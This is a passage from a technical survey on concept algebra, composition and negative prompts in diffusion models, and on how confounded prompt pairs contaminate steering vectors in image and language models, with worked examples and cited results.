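The Impressionist score minus the Art Deco score is (2, 0), so the style subspace is the brushwork axis. Projecting onto it keeps the brushwork number and sets the hat number to zero. The edit takes (0, 2) from the original prompt and (5, 0) from the Rembrandt prompt, which gives (5, 2). The picture gets Rembrandt's brushwork and keeps the original prompt's tendency towards hats.

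The example is generous to the method because brushwork and hats are at right angles. Let b_orig and b_new be the parts of the original and new scores that have nothing to do with style. If the prompts in step 1 are perfectly matched, the edited score is

(style part of x_new) + b_orig + P·(b_new − b_orig)

apart from terms that neither prompt affects. The last term is an error, which disappears only if the off-target difference is perpendicular to the style subspace. The assumptions behind the method give style and the other concepts separate subspaces, but they don't guarantee a right angle between them.

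Matching x_new closely to x_orig also makes the error smaller. But if the match were perfect, naming the style in the prompt would give the same result without any projection. Concept algebra therefore helps only with off-target changes that the new prompt introduces and the step 1 prompts do not.

### Adding scores

An older way to combine two prompts a and b is to add their differences from the empty prompt:

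ε_∅ + (ε_a − ε_∅) + (ε_b − ε_∅)

This method, called composition, doesn't restrict either prompt to one concept. In the example, combining the mathematician prompt with the Rembrandt prompt gives (1, 1) + (0, 1) + (4, 5) = (5, 7), which has more hats than the Rembrandt prompt alone.

| Method | Brushwork | Hats |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Naming Rembrandt in the prompt | 5 | 6 |
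| Composition | 5 | 7 |
| Concept algebra with matched prompts | 5 | 2 |

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) proved that composition works if each prompt changes only its own set of coordinates relative to a common baseline. SDXL combined "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat", which affect different things, but failed to combine "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse", which both determine the subject.

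The choice of baseline was very important. Bradley and colleagues trained models on simple scenes with one object each, then added scores to place several objects in one scene. This worked for a few objects when the baseline was an empty scene, but when it was the average over all one-object scenes, the result often had no objects.

A matched control prompt can serve as the baseline too. Wu and De la Torre (2024), in *Contrastive Prompts Improve Disentanglement in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, guide a picture with

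s(y) + λ·(s[x⁺](y) − s[x⁻](y))

where x⁺ might be "a portrait photo of a cat with eyeglasses" and x⁻ "a portrait photo of a cat". The baseline cancels what the rest of the sentence contributes. They applied this to models trained only on cats, dogs or human faces and measured how much the guidance changed each picture, pixel by pixel. The average change was 0.271 for cats, compared with 0.341 for ordinary guidance. For dogs it was 0.265 against 0.287, and for faces 0.104 against 0.118. Pixel distance includes the intended change as well, so a weaker edit would also lower it. The method doesn't project, so if "Rembrandt" brings hats and the baseline prompt doesn't, the guidance still adds hats.

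### Negative prompts

Users often try to remove an unwanted object by putting it in a negative prompt, which takes the place of the empty prompt in guidance:

ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(y, x₊) − w·ε(y, x₋)

In the two-number example with w = 1, ordinary guidance turns the Rembrandt score into 2 × (5, 6) − (1, 1) = (9, 11). If the prompt "hat" has the score (2, 8), using it as the negative prompt instead gives 2 × (5, 6) − (2, 8) = (8, 4). The hat number falls by 7, but the brushwork number also falls by 1, because "hat" has a brushwork number of 2 and the empty prompt has 1.

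Timing is also a problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt, the attention for that word settled on the woman's head within the first four steps. When it was in the negative prompt, the attention didn't reach the right place until the eighth. Ban and colleagues explain that the predictions for the two prompts interact only through the subtraction at the end of each step, so the negative prompt can't remove glasses from a face until the face has appeared in the picture.

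Applying a negative prompt too early can add the object it was meant to remove. In one example, a picture generated without a negative prompt had no glasses, but using "glasses" as a negative prompt during the first three steps added them. The proposed explanation is that subtracting an object's outline from a plain background also leaves an outline, which later steps fill in. Someone who uses "hat" as a negative prompt to get bareheaded control pictures should therefore check them for hats.

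As with "no mountains", writing the exclusion into the ordinary prompt works badly. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), Stable Diffusion almost always gives a nineteenth-century gentleman a moustache when the prompt describes him as "without a mustache". The paper's method adjusts the strength of the negative prompt during generation and lowers it to zero when the negative prompt is unrelated to the picture, whereas an ordinary negative prompt would still affect the picture.

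*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows examples in which SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 drew a pink elephant despite a negative prompt against it. The test was hard because the ordinary prompt also mentioned the elephant in order to exclude it.

Wang and colleagues compared negative prompting with concept algebra on the prompt "a portrait of a king". The negative prompt "male" left the kings looking male and changed other features, whereas concept algebra with the prompt "female" changed their sex. This is a single example, and asking for "female" is a clearer instruction than asking for less "male".

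### What people preferred

The main test of concept algebra combined seven styles with seven subjects that rarely occur with them in training data. The styles included Baroque painting, Gothic stained glass and Victorian botanical illustration, and the subjects included a nuclear power plant, a jazz concert and a modern office. For each of the 49 pairs, ten people saw pictures made by concept algebra, composition and direct prompting, in random order, beside one reference picture for the style and one for the subject. They ranked the methods by how well each produced the style while preserving the subject.

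| Judgement | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept algebra best | 47.6% | 2.3 points |
| Composition best | 16.4% | 1.7 points |
| Direct prompting best | 16.2% | 1.7 points |
| All bad | 19.8% | 1.8 points |

Excluding the "all bad" answers, concept algebra won 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The standard errors are those obtained by treating all 490 judgements as independent. They are probably too small, because the same ten people judged every pair and the same pictures came up ten times, but the lead is large enough that this is unlikely to matter.

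The projection may not explain their method's lead. Wang and colleagues used the original prompt alone for the first 20% of the denoising steps to preserve the content, and they don't mention doing the same for the other methods. Since the layout is set early, switching from "a nuclear power plant" to "a nuclear power plant in Baroque style" after 20% of the steps might preserve much of the content without any projection. A fourth set of pictures made this way would have shown how much the projection adds.

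The raters also gave a single judgment of both style and content, so we can't tell whether the Baroque power plants had fewer unrequested angels or clouds. A study of confounding would need to count these.

When Wang and colleagues replaced only the sex part of the mathematician's score with that of "a person", the pictures showed both men and women instead of almost only men. When they instead averaged the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", each picture showed an androgynous figure. The difference makes sense because averaging two scores corresponds to multiplying the probabilities and taking the square root, which favours pictures that are plausible under both prompts.

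### Causal separability

The sum s_Z + s_W + s_0 exists only if the picture really does have separate features for the target and for the other concepts. Wang and colleagues call this condition causal separability. Formally, the picture must be an invertible, differentiable function of three parts, Y = g(Y_Z, Y_W, ξ), with

p(y_Z, y_W, ξ | z, w) = p(ξ) · p(y_Z | z) · p(y_W | w)

So the features Y_Z that show the target can't depend on the value w of any other concept.

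Sex and species do not meet this condition, since antlers indicate maleness in deer but not in humans. Wang and colleagues tested this with a direction for sex computed from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass". They used it to replace the sex part of "a portrait of a nurse" with the sex part of "a man", and the nurses did not become men. The buck and doe prompts were well matched, so better wording would not have helped.

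Style may also break the condition, as it would for the outline of the Cubist giraffe or when a painter lets a hat's brim shade the face.

*CFGComposer* (2026), which deals with generating human motion from sound and text, gives an exact formula for what adding scores leaves out. In the notation used here,

s[a, b] = s[a] + s[b] − s[∅] + s_I

where s_I is an interaction term. It is zero if the two conditions are independent given the noisy picture.

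A crossed design could measure the interaction between a style and hats directly. Take four prompts that combine Rembrandt or Frans Hals with a hat or a bare head. If style and hats are causally separable, and the prompts really produce the combinations they name, then

(s[Rembrandt, hat] − s[Rembrandt, bare]) − (s[Hals, hat] − s[Hals, bare]) = 0

at every noisy picture. A real network will never give exactly zero, so the result needs a noise floor from paraphrases of the same four prompts. A result well above that floor would warn a researcher not to trust the projection.

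The condition also has to hold at every noise level, not just for finished pictures, and adding noise can mix features that were separate. Bradley and colleagues prove that ordinary diffusion sampling still gives the right result if a rotation of the coordinates separates the features, but they have no such guarantee for more complicated transformations. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) similarly notes that combining two distributions and then adding noise isn't the same as adding noise to each and then combining them. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) finds in theory that distributions become easier to compose at higher noise. If that carries over to concept algebra, the method should be more reliable for layout, which settles early in sampling, than for fine details.

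### When the confounder is in the subspace

Badly matched prompts cause a different problem, which can occur even if the concepts are perfectly separable. Suppose that in the two-number example the Impressionist prompt also brings hats, so that its score is (4, 3). The difference from Art Deco is now (2, 1), and the method treats this slanted line as style. The difference between the Rembrandt and original scores is (4, 4), and its projection onto the line is

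[(4 × 2 + 4 × 1) / (2² + 1²)] × (2, 1) = 2.4 × (2, 1) = (4.8, 2.4)

Adding this to the original (1, 2) gives (5.8, 4.4). The hat number has more than doubled, although the projection was supposed to keep it unchanged.

Adding more prompts can make this worse. If another style adds hats in a different proportion, the differences span the whole plane. The projection then keeps everything, and the edit equals the Rembrandt score of (5, 6), including the hats. Averaging over many prompts can cancel accidental differences, but the span of the differences includes every direction in which any of the prompts differ. Keeping only the strongest directions removes hats if few styles add them, but not if costume varies a lot between styles. The 28 styles on ChatGPT's list include Medieval, Steampunk, American West and Dutch Golden Age, all of which probably change what the mathematician wears.

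The target style shouldn't be on the list either. If the subspace comes from the Art Deco and Rembrandt prompts, their difference is (3, 4), and the edit gives about (4.4, 6.5). All of Rembrandt's hats come through because the method counts them as part of style. Wang and colleagues had Fauvism on their list when they edited the mathematician into Fauvist style, so anything else the word brought in could pass through the projection, unless it fell in one of the weak directions they discarded.

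### Food

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, found this kind of problem in practice. They treated regional cuisine as the style and the ingredient as the content. Food pictures usually contain several objects, so it is easier to see whether an edit changed the food or the things around it.

Editing a dish towards Asian cuisine often added chopsticks and small side dishes such as rice. With cooking methods such as "boiled" and "poached", the surroundings often changed while the food stayed the same. Turning bread into Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like top, and turning chicken into fast food produced a burger in the shape of a chicken. Zeng and colleagues suggest that using a single prompt for each region may be part of the cause, since whatever that prompt produces then represents the whole cuisine. For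 example, if "Japanese cuisine" mostly produces sushi, the subspace will contain sushi.

They also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require inspecting pictures. They projected predictions for many ingredient and region combinations onto the cuisine subspace and used a silhouette score to measure how well the regions separated. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are close to their own group and far from the others. They then removed each ingredient's average and spread and recalculated the score. A large increase means that ingredients had been shifting points within a subspace that should contain only cuisine.

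| Prompts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Foods with a strong regional link, bread to Japanese cuisine | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking methods, raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The first two rows use the same ingredients and regions, so the wording alone made the difference. But the better-scoring wording also produced pictures in which the composition and the shape of the chicken varied more, so a good score doesn't mean that the content stays fixed. The result for cooking methods shows another limit of the test, because a subspace that hardly distinguishes the methods also gives no increase.

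For painters, one could project prompts for many subjects onto the style subspace and check whether portraits and landscapes have different projections. This would detect confounding with the listed subjects. It could miss hats if the painter's name added them equally to every subject, because subtracting each subject's average would not remove them.

### Newer methods and models

*Concept Lancet* (2025) replaces matched prompts with a dictionary of concepts. It describes the original prediction v as a weighted sum of concept vectors, the columns of a matrix D, and chooses the weights by minimising

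‖v − D·w‖² + λ·‖w‖₁

The λ term pushes most weights to zero. The method then replaces the old concept's vector with the new concept's vector and keeps the weights. A separate entry for hats could keep hats from affecting the style weight, but the new style's vector might still contain hats.

Each vector comes from about 30 sentences that GPT-4o wrote about the concept. One of the sentences for "fireplace" in the supplement to *Concept Lancet* mentions holiday decorations. A companion concept that appears in one sentence out of 30 should have little effect on the vector, but one that appears in most of them will end up in it.

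Both methods used Stable Diffusion models. Newer models such as FLUX predict a velocity, the direction from noise to picture, instead of the noise. The same mathematics applies because, for the same noisy picture, the difference between two prompts' velocities is proportional to the difference between their scores.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, use this difference to remove concepts from FLUX.1-dev. For a painter, they subtract the velocity for "a painting by" the artist from the velocity for "a painting", which gives a direction Δ away from the artist. They then measure how far the velocity for the user's prompt points along Δ:

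s = v · Δ / ‖Δ‖

A negative s means the picture is heading towards the artist. In the simplest version, the method then removes this component and otherwise leaves the velocity unchanged.

The paper's test on nudity compares projecting with adding a multiple of Δ every time. A detector counted 605 exposed body parts in pictures from the unmodified model, 22 after adding and 155 after projecting. Projecting removed less nudity but did much less damage to unrelated pictures. The score for how well pictures match ordinary captions fell from 30.87 to 24.83 after adding, but only to 30.18 after projecting.

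The corresponding test on styles provides little evidence about painters. Even before any removal, the classifier's top prediction was never correct for Van Gogh, Leonardo or Picasso, which fits the earlier evidence that FLUX responds weakly to artists' names. The prompts are also poorly matched for isolating style, since "a painting by Van Gogh" probably makes sunflowers and starry skies more likely than "a painting" does. Zhang and colleagues want to remove an artist, so removing these subjects as well may be acceptable for their purpose.

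Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDC*, divide a complicated edit into steps and give each step its own direction. They take the direction for the first change, then subtract from each later direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones:

u_i = V_i − Σ_{j<i} [(V_i · u_j) / ‖u_j‖²] · u_j

As in the ladder of prompts, the order decides which change gets the shared part.

That order could be useful for removing a known confounder. In the two-number example, the prompts "a mathematician in a hat" and "a bareheaded mathematician" would ideally give the direction (0, 1). Subtracting the component along this direction from the contaminated style direction (2, 1) leaves (2, 0), and the edit again gives (5, 2). The subtraction also removes any part of the style that lies along the hat direction, such as the shadow under a brim. The method only works for confounders that someone has thought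 to write prompts for.

*h-Flow* (2026) similarly subtracts the part of an edit that lies along the direction preserving the original picture. It describes the remainder as containing only the new content, but subtracting that part doesn't guarantee that only the intended change is left. If an edit meant to change the brushwork also adds a hat, both are new to the picture and both can remain.

Nobody seems to have repeated the rater study on FLUX or another recent model. Newer work supports the general idea of projecting instead of adding, but the evidence that concept algebra itself can change a style while keeping the content still comes from 2023 experiments on Stable Diffusion.

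## Concept directions from pairs of prompts

Concept algebra has to recompute its style subspace at every denoising step. A concept direction takes much less computation, because a researcher computes it once from pairs of prompts and can then add it to any later picture or text. However, any confounding in the pairs carries over each time the direction is added.

The standard method is still the difference of means, v = (1/n)·Σ (h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are a layer's activations on prompts with and without the concept. Adding α·v to each activation h during generation steers the model, and α sets the strength.

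Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the same v, so it doesn't matter how the researcher pairs the prompts. Pairing is still useful as an easy way to make sure that both groups contain the same subjects.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two variants. Activation Addition uses a single pair, so the direction includes every difference between the two prompts. Representation Engineering uses many pairs and keeps the first principal component of their differences, the line along which those differences vary most.

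### What gets into the direction

Suppose that each attribute changes the activations by a fixed amount and that these changes add up. For one prompt,

h = b + z·s + a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + e

Here b is common to all prompts, z is 1 if the target concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and s is the change that the concept makes. The number a₁ is the amount of some other attribute, u₁ is the change that this attribute makes, and e is whatever is peculiar to the prompt. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

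v = s + (ā₁⁺ − ā₁⁻)·u₁ + (ā₂⁺ − ā₂⁻)·u₂ + … + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where a bar marks an average. An attribute drops out if its average is the same in both groups, even if it varies a lot within each group. Otherwise it enters the direction in proportion to the gap. Using more prompts shrinks the last term but not the systematic gaps.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows this in an image model. A direction for age, computed from pairs such as "A shot of a young woman" and "A shot of a old man", also changed gender. If, for example, 80% of the "old" prompts and 30% of the "young" ones described men, the direction would be s + 0.5·u, where s is the change from young to old and u is the change from woman to man. Using the same share of men in both groups removes the u term. Choosing the people at random removes it only approximately,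 because with 50 prompts per group and even odds of a man, the shares typically differ by about 10 percentage points.

A direction can be close to the intended one and still have a large side effect. If s and u are orthogonal and have equal length, s + 0.5·u has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with s, but adding it changes gender half as much as adding u would.

Balancing the wording isn't always enough, because the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on describe what the model represents, including details that the prompt leaves out. Pairing "old man" with "young man" balances gender, but if "old" makes the model add a cardigan, v still includes the cardigan. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also warns that imbalances can remain after explicit balancing. Its method compares the target with the average of many concepts, then suppresses the variation that the target shares with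 the others.

The averaging method can also confound a direction, even when the prompts are balanced. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) averages over all tokens of all responses, so long answers count for more than short ones. Suppose half of the questions in each group are about law and half are about cooking. If the concept makes only the legal answers longer, they will make up a larger share of the tokens in the group with the concept than in the other group, and part of the direction will represent law.

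Grouping prompts by whether the model succeeds brings a similar risk. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) covers models that label pairs of sentences as "entailment" (one follows from the other) or "contradiction". On the contradiction items, the models almost always answered "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed. The difference between successes and failures therefore mostly captured a preference for one label. Taking the first principal component didn't help, and accuracy on entailment items fell to 44.2%. One remedy is to balance successes and failures within each label.

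### Removing a painter with CASteer

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) applied the difference of means to image models to remove concepts. Its pairs name varied subjects from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, with and without the concept, as in "mud turtle, Van Gogh style" and "mud turtle". Both prompts in a pair use the same seed. The paper used 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as Snoopy. For nudity and violence, it combined 15 descriptions of people with 14 situations to get 210 pairs.

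They recorded the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, averaged it over all image locations, and computed a separate direction for each layer and step. During generation, each location's output c becomes

c′ = c − β·max(⟨v, c⟩, 0)·v

where v has length 1. The product ⟨v, c⟩ estimates how much of the concept is present, so the method leaves a location alone if the estimate is zero or negative. With β = 1 this would remove the component along v. Gaintseva and colleagues used β = 2, which reverses it.

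In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one artist was removed at a time. GPT-4o was asked to name the artist of each picture, and the change in the pictures was measured with LPIPS, which is 0 for identical pictures.

| | Removing Van Gogh | Removing Kelly McKernan |
|---|---|---|
| Removed artist recognised, before | 95% | 80% |
| Removed artist recognised, after | 25% | 5% |
| Other artists recognised, before | 95% | 83% |
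| Other artists recognised, after | 86% | 81% |
| Change in the removed artist's pictures | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Change in other artists' pictures | 0.30 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o still recognised most of the other artists, but the pictures in their styles had changed considerably. When the method removed Van Gogh's style, pictures in the styles of Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio changed about two thirds as much as pictures in his.

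The pairs may be partly responsible. "Mud turtle" on its own probably produces a photograph, so the direction would include the change from photograph to painting, which Van Gogh's style shares with Rembrandt's. Comparing "mud turtle, Van Gogh style" with the same prompt in other painters' styles would remove that change from the direction. This might not reduce the LPIPS scores by much, though, because even a small intervention early in denoising can move things around in the picture.

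Averaging over locations also affects what the direction captures. A hat that fills 5% of the picture counts a twentieth as much as an equally strong change across the whole picture. This should favour palette and texture over small objects, which helps if the target is brushwork.

The two pictures diverge even when they start from the same seed, so at later denoising steps the method compares different pictures. For SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues took directions from SDXL-Turbo using a single denoising step, so that both prompts act on the same noise.

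Gaintseva and colleagues also suggest checking what a direction contains by replacing all the cross-attention outputs with it and generating a picture. If the picture from the Van Gogh direction showed sunflowers, the researcher would have good reason to rebuild the pairs. They acknowledge that their method depends on hand-picked prompts, which can introduce human bias.

### Making one person older

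Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, computed directions in the text encoder's output instead of inside the image network. They encoded "an old person" and "a young person" and subtracted the vectors for the word "person":

Δe = e("an old person")[person] − e("a young person")[person]

They averaged this difference over many such pairs. Adding a multiple of Δe to the word "woman" in a prompt about a man and a woman makes mainly the woman look older. This works because CLIP mixes information from earlier words into the vectors for later ones, so the vector for "person" in "old person" also contains "old". For the same reason, the simple difference works only for attributes that a prompt can state before the noun.

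*Precise and Subject-Specific Attribute Control in AI Image Generation* (2025), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), gives the pair "man" and "old man" instead. This contrast is slightly different because it starts from the model's default man, whatever his age and clothes.

The simple differences had side effects unrelated to the concept. A direction for vehicle price made cars look more or less expensive, but it also turned them to face the other way.

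Baumann and colleagues therefore also learned directions from their effect on pictures. They generated a picture of a person, added noise to it, and had the model predict the clean picture from three prompts: a neutral one (x̂), one with "old" (x̂₊) and one with "young" (x̂₋). They then trained Δe so that adding α·Δe to the neutral prompt would reproduce

x̂ + α·(x̂₊ − x̂₋)

for random pictures, noise levels and values of α. The learned price direction flipped cars less often. In a test on human attributes, with 100 pictures per attribute and strength, the two methods did about equally well at increasing an attribute. When decreasing one, the simple difference changed much more of the rest of the picture.

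Learning the direction probably helps by filtering out quirks of the text encoder that have no consistent effect on pictures, but it can't remove consistent side effects, because the training target comes from the words "old" and "young". When Baumann and colleagues made a woman in a picture look older, the sofa she sat on and the plants behind her changed too. They attribute this to correlations that the image model has learned. Leaving out the direction for the first few denoising steps reduced these changes, as we would expect if the layout settles early.

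### Directions that work in both text and pictures

The direction for formal language that made people and rooms look more formal came from a broader study of models that generate both text and images with the same weights. Zeng and colleagues computed directions for eight concepts, each from 100 minimal pairs. The text pairs were short sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For the image pairs, an editing model changed one picture in two opposite ways while keeping the subject, pose, framing and background the same. The researchers inspected all the image pairs and redid the failed edits, fewer than 5% of the total.

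They then added each direction to the other medium and had a language model judge whether the steered or unsteered output showed more of the concept. Recovery is the transferred direction's score divided by the score of a direction made in the same medium. The table gives averages over three models and three ranges of layers.

| Concept | Text direction used on images | Image direction used on text |
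|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Values above 1 don't necessarily mean that transfer was excellent, because in two of the models the image directions were weak even on images, which makes the text directions look good by comparison. UniAR, the model with strong directions in both media, had average recoveries of 0.84 on images and 0.74 on text at its middle layers. The judge checked only for the target concept, so these scores don't measure what else changed.

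The formal clothes could be a confound or part of what formality means. They can't come from an imbalance in what the text pairs mention, because the pairs were sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". If the model associates careful speech with offices and suits, the suits are an extra term in v, like the old man's cardigan. Alternatively, the model may use one representation of formality for both speech and dress, in which case suits are how s looks in a picture.

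Another of their directions suggests that association is at least partly responsible. They computed it from English sentences and their French translations, which have the same content. When they used it on images in UniAR, mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters appeared, and people looked more feminine. Mansard roofs might belong to a broad concept of Frenchness, but it is hard to argue that feminine-looking people do. These observations come from example pictures, without counts.

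A crossed design could help test whether formal speech and formal clothes share a representation. The texts would describe people in suits and people in tracksuits, with each group speaking formally in half of its texts and casually in the other half. Subtracting casual from formal speech would then cancel the clothes stated in the texts. If the resulting direction still led the model to put people in suits, that would support a shared representation.

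Text and image pairs also have different weaknesses. An editing model might brighten the whole scene when it makes someone happier, but a four-word sentence has no lighting to change. Features shared by the text and image directions are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of either kind of pair. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image directions for happy and sad had a cosine similarity of 0.47, well above chance but far from identical. Both directions could still include an association that the model learned from both text and images, such as happiness with sunshine.

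### Choosing the contrast

In language models, too, the direction depends on what the researcher compares the concept with. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) defines each of its 1,036 directions by a concept and a chosen opposite, such as formality and casualness. A language model wrote a setup and then two stories from it, one for each side, so that other factors would stay the same. Each side had 1,000 stories across five languages and ten genres.

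They found that a direction can classify texts well long before it is stable. With 8 stories per side, directions separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions from different stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. If the random error in the average shrinks in the usual way, the similarity should be about

1 / (1 + r/n)

for some constant r. Fitting r to the results for 8 stories predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues measured. (For two halves of the full set the formula gives about 0.98, slightly below the measured 0.994 to 0.995.) High agreement only means that the random error is small. If the stories about deception are always tenser than those about honesty, every sample will put tension into the direction.

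Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, treat the construction of contrasts as a central problem, because the two sets of prompts often differ in length, grammar and format as well as in the concept. They wanted directions that turn one word into a related one, such as "treasury" into "bank". Their prompts, inspired by the game Hangman, ask a model to guess a word from clues:

- for "bank": money, finance, teller, account
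- for "treasury": money, finance, bonds, reserve

The shared clues keep both prompts on the same topic, and the others point to one word. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Four filters then removed lists that

- gave away the answer, used vague clues or differed by more than two tokens in length
- failed a second check by GPT-4o
- produced activations that a simple classifier couldn't tell apart
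- nearly duplicated another list.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remained. Averaging over them should cancel much of what is specific to "teller" or "bonds", if the clues vary enough.

The researchers tested 15 target words by having models complete sentences, and GPT-4o scored the shift towards the target word from 0 to 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Hangman direction scored 1.28 on sentences that suited the target word, 0.66 on those that suited the related word, and 0.18 on unrelated ones. A direction made by subtracting the words' input vectors scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.24, and made the text much less fluent. The comparison is weak evidence for the Hangman format, because the subtraction baseline also skips the model's intermediate layers, where the context gives a word its meaning.

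A direction from "treasury" alone didn't reliably change sentences that would have ended in "lender" or "branch". Averaging the directions from five related words raised the first two scores to 1.46 and 0.79, and gave 0.59 for related words that Wang and colleagues had left out of the average. For painters, the equivalent would be to contrast Rembrandt with several of his contemporaries, each in prompts for the same kind of portrait.

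The same format also worked for behaviour. The next table compares it with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a difference-of-means method that used multiple-choice questions as pairs here. Higher values are better on relevant prompts, and lower values are better on unrelated ones.

| Target behaviour and prompts | No steering | CAA | Hangman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmful requests | 0.46 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
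| Refusal, unrelated prompts | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Honesty, leading claims by users | 0.39 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| Honesty, unrelated prompts | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The Hangman directions produced more of the intended effect than CAA's, and about half as much of it in the wrong places. The cause could be the shared clues, the filters or the averaging over three contrasts, since the method differs from CAA in all three. Wang and colleagues describe the behavioural results as preliminary. They check for damage by measuring whether the target appears where it shouldn't and how fluent the text is, so they would miss a fluent answer that had changed in some other way.

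### When several directions fit equally well

A direction that has the intended effect need not be the model's own representation of the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. For a small α, steering changes the output by approximately α·J·v, where the matrix J says how sensitive each output is to each activation. If there is a vector v₀ with J·v₀ = 0, then

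J·(v + v₀) = J·v

and adding any multiple of v₀ to v has no effect on the output either. Infinitely many directions then fit the same behaviour, and observing the behaviour can't identify the right one. Since J depends on the prompt, the argument needs a v₀ that works for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath think there are many such vectors. Over 200 prompts, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B effectively varied along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that this doesn't directly measure which changes leave the output unaffected. The small number of prompts also limits the number of dimensions that could be found, which could not exceed 199 if each prompt supplied one vector.

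They then added random components at right angles to the directions for traits such as formality and politeness. The trait scores mostly changed little, which they take as support for the theorem. But adding the random components moved the model's raw output scores for the next token between 54% and 105% as far as the original steering had. A trait score doesn't register most other changes, which is a good reason to measure off-target attributes separately.

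Venkatesh and Kurapath also list four conditions, based on known results, under which identification becomes possible:

- **Independence:** the underlying attributes vary independently, do not follow a normal distribution, and combine linearly in the activations.
- **Sparsity:** the true direction has few nonzero entries, and the researcher observes its effect on enough outputs.
- **Several environments:** the unwanted correlations change from one setting to another while the concept's effect stays the same.
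- **Consistency across layers:** the directions at different layers have a known or estimable relation.

Their experiments don't test whether using these conditions recovers the right direction.

Control prompts can help with two of them. A crossed design makes the stated attributes independent, and varying the subject provides several environments. Suppose that a painter's name raises the share of pictures with hats by 60 percentage points in portraits and by 10 in landscapes (invented numbers). Under the additive model, the two directions are

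- v_portrait = s + 0.6·u
- v_landscape = s + 0.1·u

Their difference is 0.5·u, so subtracting a fifth of it from v_landscape leaves s. The hat rates come from counting hats in the pictures. The calculation assumes that the name's other effects are the same in portraits and landscapes, which a researcher could check by adding more subjects.

### Measuring and forecasting side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurement of how steering with a direction changes behaviours other than its target. They computed difference-of-means directions for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and refusal, in three language models. Before using a direction, they checked that steering with it significantly changed the target behaviour in the intended way on at least one type of prompt, and never significantly in the wrong way. Between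 47 and 52 directions per model passed. The check doesn't require a direction to change its target behaviour more than it changes others.

For each direction that passed, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four answers per strength. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. They then built a cross-effect matrix, in which entry M_ij is the slope of behaviour j's score against the strength of direction i, averaged over prompts.

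After correction for multiple tests, 33% to 50% of the off-target entries were significant, or about 22 to 33 side effects per direction. A typical significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come from disturbing the model in general.

One pattern, running from elaborate to terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Ong and colleagues treat it as an interaction between behaviours. It might partly result from confounding in the contrast prompts, if the prompts for initiative or thoroughness also ask for more detail. Rebuilding the directions from pairs balanced for detail would help separate the two explanations.

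The similarity between two directions is a poor predictor of steering's side effects. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity is the same whichever direction comes first, so it can't predict both effects correctly in these cases. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

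Ong and colleagues forecast the effects from ordinary, unsteered text instead. They fitted a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place, and a probe r_j that predicts the score for behaviour j from the later layer. The forecast is

M̂_ij = ⟨W·v_i, r_j⟩

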